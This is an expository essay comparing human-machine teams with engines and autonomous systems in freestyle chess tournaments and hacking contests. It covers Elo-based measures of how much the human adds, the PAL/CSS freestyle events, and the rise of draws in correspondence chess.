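# Human-machine teams against automated opponents in chess and hacking contests

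## What is compared when people and machines compete?

A human-machine team is one or more people working on a task with one or more computer programs. Such teams have faced automated opponents often enough to leave a useful record in two kinds of contest, chess and hacking competitions. In a hacking competition, teams look for security flaws in software that the organisers have prepared, and earn points for exploiting or repairing them. Both kinds of contest have fixed rules and a final score, so they offer evidence on whether a team with a person in the loop can stay level with an automated opponent that keeps improving. A person in the loop chooses, approves or corrects the machine's actions during the task. The same question matters for the defence of real computer networks.

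In chess, people working with engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves) beat engines playing alone in 2005, but the advantage later shrank. In hacking, fully automatic systems lost to human teams in 2016, and by 2025 such systems were working for days without a human operator. "The machine won" and "the team won" are claims about different pairs of opponents, but people often treat a result about one pair as evidence about another. This can make both histories look like a single story about machines catching up.

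### Three comparisons

To test directly whether the person should stay once the machine is there, a human-machine team has to compete against the same machine working alone, or at least attempt the same tasks. Other contests measure different things: a machine playing a person shows whether the machine has passed human skill at the task, and a team playing a person shows whether the machine is a useful aid.

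Some imaginary scores on a set of puzzles make the difference plain.

| Entrant | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ana, alone | 60 |
| Ben, alone | 52 |
| Machine, alone | 80 |
| Ben with the machine | 74 |

Ben and the machine, working as a team, outscore every person in the table. The team scores 22 points more than Ben alone but 6 points less than the machine alone. A reader who saw only the scores of Ana, Ben and the team would rightly advise every player to get a machine, but might also wrongly conclude that the machine needs Ben to do that well.

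The human contribution is the team's result minus the same machine's result when working alone under the same conditions. Ben's contribution is 74 − 80 = −6. He could be skilled and still have a negative contribution if he overruled the machine when it was right or spent his time on answers that needed no checking.

Human contribution, the team's score minus the machine's score alone, has been both positive and negative in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, so the human contribution was −4 percentage points. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the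 time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, a contribution of +17 points. The paper uses "augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI. The margin of synergy for the birds is only 9 points, because it is measured against the person, who was more accurate than the AI. Human contribution always uses the machine as the baseline, which suits a contest in which the practical alternative to a team is to let the machine play by itself.

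Studies seldom report how well the AI performs alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, a review that AI agents carry out and update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 measured differences between teams and people alone from 420 papers. Only 171 of them, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. Teams outperformed people by about half a standard deviation across the whole set, but in the small subset they did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever party did better alone. These averages are rough, and less certain than the finding that AI-alone scores are scarce, because the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and the studies that tested the AI alone may be unusual in other ways.

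The standard of "the same machine under the same conditions" is also hard to meet. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 players who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour university hacking contest. In parallel, they ran AI agents, language models that plan and use tools over many steps towards a goal, on the same 17 new puzzles. The best agent scored enough to come second among the human teams. The researchers attributed much of the gap to the players, who wrote poor prompts and left out context. They may well be right, but the scores alone cannot establish this because the two groups used different systems. The players' assistant offered a range of models, while the agents ran on three models from one family and came with their own software for planning and using tools. The second-place score was also the best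 from twelve combinations of agent and model. Isolating the human contribution would require running the same agent with and without a person, with equal time and spending.

### Measuring strength in chess

Chess has an unusually good scale for such differences. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game, in the form that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, takes from Elo's 1978 book, is

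E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 2,600 faces one rated 2,400, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points and the weaker about 24. The conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, gives the same figures for any rating gap from 198 to 206 points.

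The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, and the size of a point is a convention. The lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace the formula's divisor of 400 to the US Chess Federation, which already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player. Elo wanted a player rated one class above an opponent to score roughly 75%, and a divisor of twice the class width gives very nearly that score.

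FIDE's table also works in reverse, converting a score into a rating difference. Suppose a centaur (one or more people playing together with one or more engines) plays 100 games against its own engine, on the same hardware and with the same time limit, and scores 57 points. The table converts 57% into a difference of 50 rating points, which is the human contribution.

Berg points out in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that an expected score differs from a probability of winning because it also includes draws, each worth half a point. A score of 76 from 100 games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. The difference matters for engines because they often draw. In the engine games Berg examined, opponents of equal rating drew between 46% and 84% of the time, and stronger engines drew more often. If 84 games out of 100 are drawn, a side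 that wins all the others still scores only 58, which FIDE's table converts into 57 rating points. A small rating gap between a centaur and an engine can therefore mean that the person adds little, or that too many games are drawn for a stronger side to gain a large lead.

In the same data, the first move is worth about 35 rating points among strong human players and 39 among engines, so a fair match needs equal turns with White. Human underdogs do somewhat better than the formula predicts, and engine underdogs do somewhat worse. Berg's engine ratings come from programs playing other programs, so subtracting a grandmaster's FIDE rating from one of them gives a rough guess at best of the difference in strength.

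When the right match has not been played, an analyst can grade moves from other games instead. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade moves from tournaments held from 2005 to 2008 that allowed any mix of people and engines. Ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, centaurs (teams of people and engines) took 85 of the top 100 places, although the comparison included about as many performances by engines alone. Ranked by average error per move, centaurs took slightly under half. Agreement with one engine is a doubtful measure of strength, so the error figures probably deserve more weight, but neither measure compares a centaur with its own engine playing alone.

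### Measuring strength in hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, the flag is usually a string of text that a team can reach only by solving a security problem. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main formats.

The jeopardy format, which is much more common, is a set of separate puzzles. One puzzle might be a program on a remote server that crashes and prints the flag when a player sends it more data than it has room for. Another might be a message in a faulty cipher, or a damaged file with the flag somewhere inside. Teams submit each flag to an automatic scoring system for points. They cannot interfere with one another's servers, so a strong team does not stop a weak one from solving puzzles.

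Jeopardy contests are convenient for measuring human contribution because an organiser can give identical puzzles to a machine and to a team that uses it. However, many contests set a puzzle's final value by the number of teams that solve it, so entering a dozen copies of one machine would change everyone's points. Comparing the number of puzzles solved, rather than points, avoids this problem.

In the attack-defence format, teams attack their rivals while protecting their own services. According to CTFtime, a website that covers these competitions, each team usually receives a network or a single computer with vulnerable services, and has some time to repair them and write attacks before the organisers connect everyone. Janse van Rensburg and Baker describe a common scoring method that awards points at regular intervals, such as every minute, for each computer a team controls. The rules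 typically require services to stay available, because otherwise the safest defence would be to switch everything off.

An attack-defence score, like a chess result, depends on the opponents. A very capable team can seize the servers early and lock the others out, leaving them with almost no points. A machine run on its own a week later, against different rivals, would not face the same conditions as the team did.

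The automatic entrants in contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, were cyber reasoning systems. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) defines them as fully autonomous machines that identify, exploit and patch flaws in binary code, the compiled form in which programs run. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the later systems, which worked on source code in the programming languages C and Java but followed a similar sequence of jobs.

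The system first has to find a flaw. A standard method is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Newer systems also use language models to pick out suspicious passages of code or to write small scripts that generate promising inputs. The system then has to produce a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, which a referee can check by running the program. Finally, it has to change the code to remove the flaw while keeping the program's proper functions intact. Deleting the faulty feature would stop the crash but fail the test. Teams in attack-defence contests may not unplug their servers for much the same reason.

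### What the person does

The phrase "with a person" covers very different jobs. A person may decide each step and use the machine for suggestions, or supervise the machine as it does the work and rarely intervene. People may also build the system beforehand and then let it compete without intervening.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the first two jobs more finely, using a scale of five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with one research assistant whose model and tools stay the same. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and opens the reports, and the assistant offers search terms. When the user is a consultant, the assistant plans and carries out the work and asks for preferences along the way; the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over. An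 observer can only monitor, according to the summary of the scale in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC) (2026)*. Such scales are older than language models, and the same document traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. So an entrant's running alone may reflect the rules more than its ability. DARPA's 2025 final is an example, since the contest required systems that find flaws and generate patches "without human intervention", as *PatchIsland (2026)* describes them.

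The ladder describes what users do while the agent runs, so it has no rung for the people who built the agent. Builders are not in the loop either. The machine's solo score already reflects their skill, so subtracting that score from the team's leaves their skill out of the human contribution. A human contribution of zero therefore shows only that nobody improved the result during the run, not that people are dispensable.

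Roles can also shift within a single event. Tang and colleagues found that teams gave the AI larger and larger tasks as their contest went on. Such a team's final score reflects several ways of working together, and the logs are a better guide than the score to which of them helped.

### Running without a person

A system that needs no operator can still be very narrow. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may process sums all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but can do very little. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

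Contest machines can be autonomous without being general. *Defining AI Agents (2026)*, a compendium of definitions, notes that levels of autonomy correlate with levels of generality in the scheme of Morris and colleagues. That may describe many products fairly, but a chess engine can play all night unattended and can only choose chess moves. The 2025 finalists ran for about 143 hours without people, but the organisers chose the software, fixed the budget and accepted only four kinds of submission. Those hours are good evidence that the systems were reliable on a task someone else had set, but no evidence that they could choose a target of their own or would pursue one.

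## How did people with chess engines beat engines alone?

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, each with a PC beside him. Kasparov had lost to IBM's Deep Blue the year before. He wanted to see how well people could play with engines as partners and named the format advanced chess. Each player had 60 minutes per game and could run engines throughout. They could consult a database of past games only in the third and fourth games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*.

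Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but a month later, playing with engines in León, they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010) argues in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that his superior calculation stopped winning games because an engine warned each player of blunders, so the contest shifted towards planning and new opening ideas. The play-off fits this account. Polhill (1998) reports in *Chess*, a newspaper column that dismisses the match as futile, that Kasparov won a five-minute game in which neither man had time to use his computer.

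This evidence comes from only eleven games. Topalov also drew level late in León, where he trailed 2½–1½ after four games, as The Independent reported at the time. At most, the result shows that engines can narrow the gap between two people. Both men had engines, so the match could not show whether either team was stronger than its engine alone.

### The 2005 tournament

From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments with the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*. In these PAL/CSS freestyle events, an entrant could be a person, an engine, or any mixture of people, engines and books, so human-machine teams could face unassisted engines. PAL was also developing Hydra, a chess supercomputer with purpose-built hardware, and entered two versions in the first tournament. Hydra was clearly strong. *Adams outclassed by HYDRA* (van den Herik, Nunn and Levy,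 2005) reports on its match that year against the English grandmaster Michael Adams.

Forty-eight entrants from twenty countries played in the qualifier. The best of them joined grandmasters and leading computer teams in a main event of 43 entrants and eight rounds, with 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the scores, including these:

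| Entrant | Who or what was playing | Points out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two people with three PCs | 6½ |
| V_Dobrov | A grandmaster's team with computers | 5½ |
| Dieb Fritz | Engines alone on a four-processor server | 5 |
| Ares01 | Hydra on 32 processors, with some human intervention | 4 |
| Zor_champ | Hydra on 16 processors, alone | 3½ |

Neither Hydra reached the quarter-finals. The larger one had a human operator and scored half a point more than the smaller, but it also ran on different hardware, and its developers had installed it two days before the start without testing it fully. The difference in score is therefore not evidence of how much the operator helped.

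Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only unassisted machine in the quarter-finals was Dieb Fritz, which had finished ahead of both Hydras and most of the field. It then lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a titled player with a computer was generally much stronger than a computer running alone on far better hardware. That seems fair for a rapid event in 2005, although the strongest entrant had no titled player.

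### What ZackS did

ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7, and many spectators assumed ZackS was a grandmaster. Some suspected Kasparov, who denied it. After the final, the team turned out to be Steven Cramton, who coached soccer and ran a snowboarding program at a school in New Hampshire, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator with a degree in statistics. Their US Chess Federation ratings were 1,685 and just under 1,400, which are ordinary for club players. In the final, they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2,600 by 2½–1½, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

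The team's own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005), describes modest equipment. The fastest of their three PCs had an AMD 3200+ processor and 384 megabytes of memory; the other two were Pentium machines running at 2.8 and 1.6 gigahertz. One computer belonged to Cramton's father. They relied mainly on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and occasionally ran two others. They also had endgame tablebases, files that give the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

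For each move, Cramton and Stephen usually shortlisted three candidates or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on what the engines agreed on. They then divided the lines between them to analyse. When one of them found a strong line, they looked at it together and compared the different engines' evaluations.

Much of the work came before the games. Stephen told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. In the decisive third game of the final, the team chose an opening he had tested in hundreds of those games and that Dobrov had no reason to expect. On move 16 they played an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game. By then they had more time than they started with, because each move added seconds to their clock, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

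On move 23 they overruled their engines, nearly all of which recommended a quiet pawn move, and played a queen move that would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They won, although that does not prove the engines' move was worse.

The method had limits. In the quarter-final against Rentner2, a German international master with a computer, ZackS did not have time to evaluate a complicated position clearly, chose badly and nearly lost. In the next game, the teammates argued over a promising position, missed the best continuation and lost their advantage.

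### Kasparov's claim about process

In his essay, Kasparov argues that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other entrants' faster machines. He concludes more generally that a weak player with a machine and a better process is superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

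ZackS scored 12½ points from 15 games in the first two stages and then won three knockout matches, which is hard to put down to luck. This one tournament supports part of the explanation, since it shows that a team could win at this level without a strong chess player. ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth event under another name.

ZackS's win is much weaker evidence that process was the cause. Nobody measured the grandmasters' procedures or had them try the amateurs' method. Kasparov inferred that ZackS had the better process largely from its win. Opening preparation and long practice with particular engines would explain the result about as well, unless "process" includes those too. The final was close, with one win and three draws. If two equally strong teams drew three games in every four, each would have a 29% chance of winning a four-game match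 outright. Nobody entered Shredder 8 or Fritz 8 alone on the ZackS computers, so we don't know how much the humans contributed.

In a broader study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players across conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that skill at playing with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess skill. This gives some support to Kasparov's view that the two abilities differ, but it does not identify a winning procedure.

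### What people did for the engines

Engines of the period had weaknesses that people could exploit. They searched enormous numbers of possible continuations to a limited depth, then scored each final position based on the pieces and their placement. The score did not reflect trouble just beyond the last move examined, a weakness that players call the horizon effect. Scores could also be wrong for certain kinds of position.

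The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, lists four ways a person could help. He considers noticing where engines disagree the most important. If Fritz ranks one move first and Shredder another, the player enters Fritz's move, has both engines analyse the replies, follows the most dangerous reply a few moves further and checks whether their evaluations converge. The player then repeats the process with Shredder's move. If the engines still disagree, the player has to decide which to trust in that type of position. This was easier when programs had recognisable weaknesses, such as poor judgement of blocked pawns. ZackS counted knowledge of each engine's tendencies among their main strengths.

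Following a line in this way also focuses the computer's search. An engine left at the current position spreads its search over many continuations. When a player steps forward along one line, the engine starts from a later point and searches further ahead. People could also save effort by ruling out unpromising lines or playing an obvious recapture at once. The Danish player who won the fifth event in 2007 ran two copies of the engine Rybka. One followed a single line as deeply as it could on a fast computer, while the other showed the best two to four alternatives, so he could see at a glance how many moves were worth checking.

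A person could also steer the game towards positions that engines evaluated badly. In Kosyrev's win, Dieb Fritz hemmed in its own bishop on move 17 with a pawn advance that left two of its pawns fixed on the bishop's colour of squares. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until little besides that bad bishop remained, and won the endgame more than twenty moves later. ChessBase's commentator conjectured that only a person could have planned so far ahead. The 2007 winner left a clearer record of steering a game this way. In one qualifying game he seemed headed for a draw, but he knew that Rybka evaluated distant pawn endings badly. He searched by hand for a way into one and found a surprising rook check that led to a winning ending. None of the engines he tried identified the strength of the check in a reasonable time.

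Finally, people could exploit an engine's opening book, the stored list of opening moves that it plays without calculating. An opponent who learned the book could look before the game for a line that ended in a flawed position for the engine, then play towards it. Programmers could reduce this risk by having the engine vary its choices. ZackS used a similar approach against a human opponent, Dobrov, in the final, using a database of his earlier games to predict his replies.

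Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who covered the series, saw this as a change in how people used the computer. Computerschach & Spiele's *Freestyle* describes the earlier practice as a "blunder check", in which the engine caught errors in a person's moves. After ZackS, the leading teams tried to use all the resources of their hardware and software.

### The later tournaments

The second event, in 2006, came closest to comparing a team with its own engine playing alone. Zor_champ won, this time with a person working alongside Hydra. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote Rybka, came second playing with Rybka, and that an unassisted copy of Rybka came third. The result favours the teams with people, but Rajlich finished only one place above the unassisted copy, and the two Rybka entries may have had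 different hardware or opening books.

Those games allowed 45 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move. For the third event the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds to give the human side "more opportunity for analysis", in the words of Nickel's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*. Even with the longer games, Nickel reported, an English entrant using only an engine tied with Rajlich for first place in the main stage.

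In 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing without human help, finished first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth Freestyle tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came sixth of ten in the final. Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both international masters, won that final as a team (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). By then, unassisted engines could beat most mixed teams, but the best teams still finished ahead of them.

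### Regan's comparison

A ten-player final gives each entrant only nine games, too few for a precise rating. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, tried to measure the difference from the players' moves rather than their results. Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain well over a thousand decisions.

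The method comes from Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). A strong engine first assigns a value to every reasonable move in a position. If the best move is worth half a pawn to the player (+0.50) and the player chose one worth +0.42, the error is 0.08 pawns. The method then models an imaginary player with two settings. Sensitivity (s) controls how well the player distinguishes moves of similar value, and consistency (c) controls how reliably the player avoids poor moves. For any position, the model uses the engine's values to calculate the probability that such a player would choose each move.

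Regan and Haworth matched the settings to Elo ratings by fitting them to tournament games between people of known strength. Settings of s = 0.10 and c = 0.50 correspond to a rating of about 2,500, and s = 0.05 and c = 0.55 to about 3,050. To rate a new set of games, the researchers find the settings that best reproduce the moves played and convert them to a rating.

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, 2014) applied this method to the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS events. For comparison, they used games between seven of the strongest engines of 2007 and 2008, taken from CEGT, a website that ran long matches between programs. The ranges in brackets extend two standard errors either side of each estimate.

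| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals (129 games) | 3,106 (3,078–3,133) | 3,112 (3,084–3,141) |
| Engines alone (84 games) | 2,985 (2,954–3,016) | 3,056 (3,023–3,088) |
| Difference | 121 | 56 |

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 121 points means an expected score of about 67%, and a lead of 56 points means about 58%. The researchers introduced the 60-move limit because the engines' games ran much longer. The limit removed about 30 moves from the average engine game but fewer than 6 from the average freestyle game, and it cut the lead by more than half. The remaining lead is probably real but less certain, at a little over two and a half standard errors.

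Regan's earlier study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covered more games with simpler measures. It compared 850 freestyle performances with 425 from international computer tournaments and 424 from CEGT matches. A wider ranking added championship games from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. The centaurs did less well on average error than on agreement with the judging engine because the CEGT engines made smaller errors than engines in the other computer events. The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move.

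The 2014 paper makes the centaurs' high agreement with the judge look less impressive. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle games contained more forcing positions, in which one move is clearly best. They estimated that the same player, rated 3,050, would choose the engine's first move 65.0% of the time in the freestyle positions and 59.5% in the engines' positions. Regan's *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent* explains, in discussing cheating, that strong players tend to find a move that stands out, so matching an engine on it means little.

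The choice of grading engine also matters. Regan first graded these games with Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. Related engines tend to evaluate positions similarly and make the same mistakes, so Rybka 3 could have favored teams that followed an earlier version's recommendations. He repeated the study with Stockfish 4; during the freestyle years, only its predecessor, Glaurung, existed. The 2014 ratings, however, again rely on Rybka 3. The comparison group of seven engines also included an earlier Rybka, which may offset some of the bias, but nobody knows how much.

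When engines undervalue a strong move, such as the rook check that won the pawn ending, using an engine as the judge may also record that move as the player's error. This bias works against the centaurs and would hide the kind of help that people claimed to give.

The 2014 figures also do not isolate how much people contributed to the lead. The CEGT engines each ran on a single processor core, while freestyle teams could use any hardware they could get, and ChessBase assumed that most finalists in 2006 had at least one dual-processor machine. Better computers may therefore account for some of the 56-point lead. One of the three freestyle finals also included Mission Control, which had no human help. By November 2013, the leading engines, playing alone, had reached 3,083 on the same scale, within the margin of error of the freestyle finalists of 2007 and 2008.

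## Do people still add anything to a chess engine?

By 2013 the answer seemed to depend on how much time the players had. Tyler Cowen had argued in his book *Average Is Over* that a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone. He then reported on Marginal Revolution that members of RybkaForum, a discussion site for computer chess, had begun to doubt it. People had been no use for some time at 30 or 60 seconds a game. Some members thought people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game either, although the best teams had still been ahead at that speed in about 2008. They thought people still helped in correspondence chess, at a day per move.

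Cowen thought people helped most by comparing engines. This took longer as the engines improved, because a person had to follow their lines further to find a disagreement that mattered. In a fast game, people had little time to help but could still make mistakes. These were impressions from a forum, and Cowen said they needed systematic testing.

### Freestyle chess after 2008

The Freestyle Battle 2014 offered something close to a test at the disputed speed. Thirty entrants met each other once online between February and April, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move. Before every round they could choose to play as a centaur, entering the moves by hand, or to let an engine play by itself from an opening book they had prepared. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the results between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds:

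| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

The centaurs led 53½–42½, but they had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with White in half the games they would have scored a little over 54%, equivalent to a lead of about 30 Elo points. They won 24 games and lost 13. If the two sides were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten, so the centaurs were probably a little better.

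The centaurs' whole lead came from games against the three public engines. Cryptic, a private program that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful machines, scored evenly against them. Either the program or the hardware made up for whatever the people added.

Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded from this that the centaurs gained mainly from better openings and had almost no advantage without one. He also notes that an engine playing alone loses no time to human handling, so it leaves its opening book with extra minutes on the clock, and that it keeps analysing without interruption during the opponent's turn.

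In one game between two centaurs, a person could have helped the engines but didn't. On move 34 Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines scored it as a draw, and he traded into an equal ending instead. In later tests on a four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. When the tester entered the check and the next three obvious moves by hand, Stockfish took about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that makes the check work. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on the move, and during that time his opponent noticed the danger.

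Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points from 29 games, a point ahead of the runner-up (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The winning team had four members, including a specialist in opening books and databases. The runner-up worked alone, according to Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014).

In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) lists 15 games, out of 435, that were affected by input errors, software bugs, premature resignations and similar accidents. He judged that five of them would otherwise have been draws. The causes in those five were two mouse slips, one wrongly entered move, one engine bug and one blunder in an ending that the tablebases give as drawn. About two-thirds of the tournament's games were draws, so accidents like these could move an entrant several places.

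Three years later the same server held the Ultimate Challenge, where most entrants were engines playing alone. Molina, who played in it as Ozymandias, posted a table from late in the event in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. It lists each entrant's results separately for games with and without a person. In total, the centaurs scored 209½ points from 425 games (49.3%) and the engines 534½ from 1,063 (50.3%), counting a game once for each player. Games between two centaurs always give the centaurs exactly half the points, so their three-point shortfall must come from games against engines. Without three very weak centaurs, the rest scored above 50% overall. Two unassisted engines led the table with 11½ points from 20 games, and three centaurs and another engine were half a point behind.

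These figures are approximate, because Molina found the wrong playing mode recorded for eight games and altered some results that he thought did not reflect the play. Still, the lead that centaurs held in 2014 is gone. Engines made some of the remaining errors. One of the leader's opponents, an engine whose opening book nobody was maintaining, followed a line to move 26 that had lost a game four rounds earlier. Somebody could have corrected the book between rounds without touching the engine during a game.

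In December 2017, Marginal Revolution, the blog that had carried Cowen's report, responded to AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, with a post titled *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017). AlphaZero's developers had compared it only with another engine, not with a centaur. Their results gave reason to expect that people would have stronger engines as partners, and perhaps less to do themselves.

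### Draws in correspondence chess

If people need time to improve on an engine, they should do best in correspondence chess. The world championship final of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF, usually has 17 players who all play one another, making 136 games. In the first final, in the early 1950s, players drew 26% of their games. In the tenth, which began in 1978, they drew 43%. The Correspondence Chess League of America, CCLA, has counted the results of every final up to the 32nd:

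| Final | Years | Games | Decisive | Draws | Draws, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 136 | 56 | 80 | 58.8 |
| 23rd | 2007–2011 | 136 | 50 | 86 | 63.2 |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 35 | 101 | 74.3 |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 75.0 |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 24 | 112 | 82.4 |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 16 | 120 | 88.2 |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 136 | 20 | 116 | 85.3 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 13 | 123 | 90.4 |
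| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 9 | 127 | 93.4 |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 15 | 121 | 89.0 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 17 | 119 | 87.5 |

One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, so it is weak evidence of even a small recovery. He seems to have forfeited those games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that they stopped abruptly in otherwise satisfactory positions. According to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member of the US Chess forum ran a couple of them through Stockfish and found the final positions equal. Without that player's games, at most four of the remaining 120 were decisive, and the draw rate was about 97%.

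Winning scores shrank as well. Marjan Šemrl took the 24th title with six wins and ten draws, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Aleksandr Dronov took the 29th with three wins. Jon Edwards took the 32nd with two, one against the player who forfeited and the other after an opponent recorded the wrong move. Three people shared the 31st title, and ten shared the 33rd, which ended in 2025.

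After 55 games of that 33rd final had finished, all drawn, a poster in the thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said he would not be surprised if the whole event produced only one win, caused by somebody miscopying an engine's move. Another poster said one finalist, Tansel Turgut, had a computer running 256 processing threads. If so, the hardware was not enough to win him the title outright, since he shared it with nine others.

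The same thing happens far below championship level. In a recent ICCF preliminary group, six players rated from 1,938 to 2,410 drew all 15 games among themselves, and each beat the seventh player. The Elo formula gives the highest-rated of the six an expected score of 94% against the lowest, but they drew. All six also tied on the standard tie-breaks, so their order depended on the next criterion, which favored players with lower ratings at the start of play.

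### Changes to the rules

ICCF has changed how it breaks ties. In the 24th final, the first tie-break was the Sonneborn-Berger score, the sum of the final scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those the player drew with. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* lists the number of wins ahead of that score. Counting wins first places a player who wins two games, loses one and draws the rest above a player who wins one and draws the rest.

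ICCF's conditions for an event that began in 2021 limit each player to one draw offer every ten moves and let players claim a result from tablebases that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces. Such a claim saves months of pointless moves but removes the last stage at which an opponent might make a mistake. ICCF applied both rules again to an event running from 2024 to 2026. It gives no reason for them, so they may be a response to the number of draws or just routine administration.

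Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a new tie-break proposed to ICCF's 2023 congress in Amsterdam and hopes it will encourage more competitive play. Because a tie-break can't make a drawn position winnable, it can only make players more willing to avoid the safest lines.

### Who wins the decisive games?

The sceptical reading is that people now contribute nothing and the engines are drawing with one another. The writer Gwern held a version of this view by 2018. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays his argument that engines were always going to keep improving until the person became a liability, and that the centaur era in chess had lasted barely a decade. That fits freestyle chess quite well, since the centaurs' advantage was plain in 2005 and gone by 2017.

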